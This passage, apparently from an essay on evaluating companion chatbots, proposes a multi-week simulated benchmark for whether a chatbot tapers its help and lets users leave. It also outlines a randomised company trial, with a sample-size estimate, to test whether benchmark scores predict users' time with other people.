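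A single reply also can't show whether a chatbot reduces its help over time. "Ask her about her holiday" may be good advice in the first week and too much help in the tenth. A better benchmark could simulate twelve weeks of conversations and check whether the chatbot remembers the homework, lets the user leave and gives fewer suggestions as the user improves. The user would still be simulated, so the software would generate any improvement in their social life.

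To find out whether a benchmark predicts human contact, researchers would have to assign people to chatbots with different scores and compare how much time they spend with others. Small differences in Lend an Ear scores hardly predicted which conversations people preferred, and benchmark scores for boundaries could predict human contact just as poorly.

Companies are well placed to run this test, because they can already give randomly chosen users different versions of an app to see which keeps them longer. They could also ask those users each month how many people they had spent time with. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, half the size of the effect on loneliness in the deactivation trial, would take about 6,300 answers per version. A company whose app has 100,000 monthly users could collect enough if about 13% replied. It would also have to contact people who had deleted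 the app, or it would miss those who left because they had made friends.
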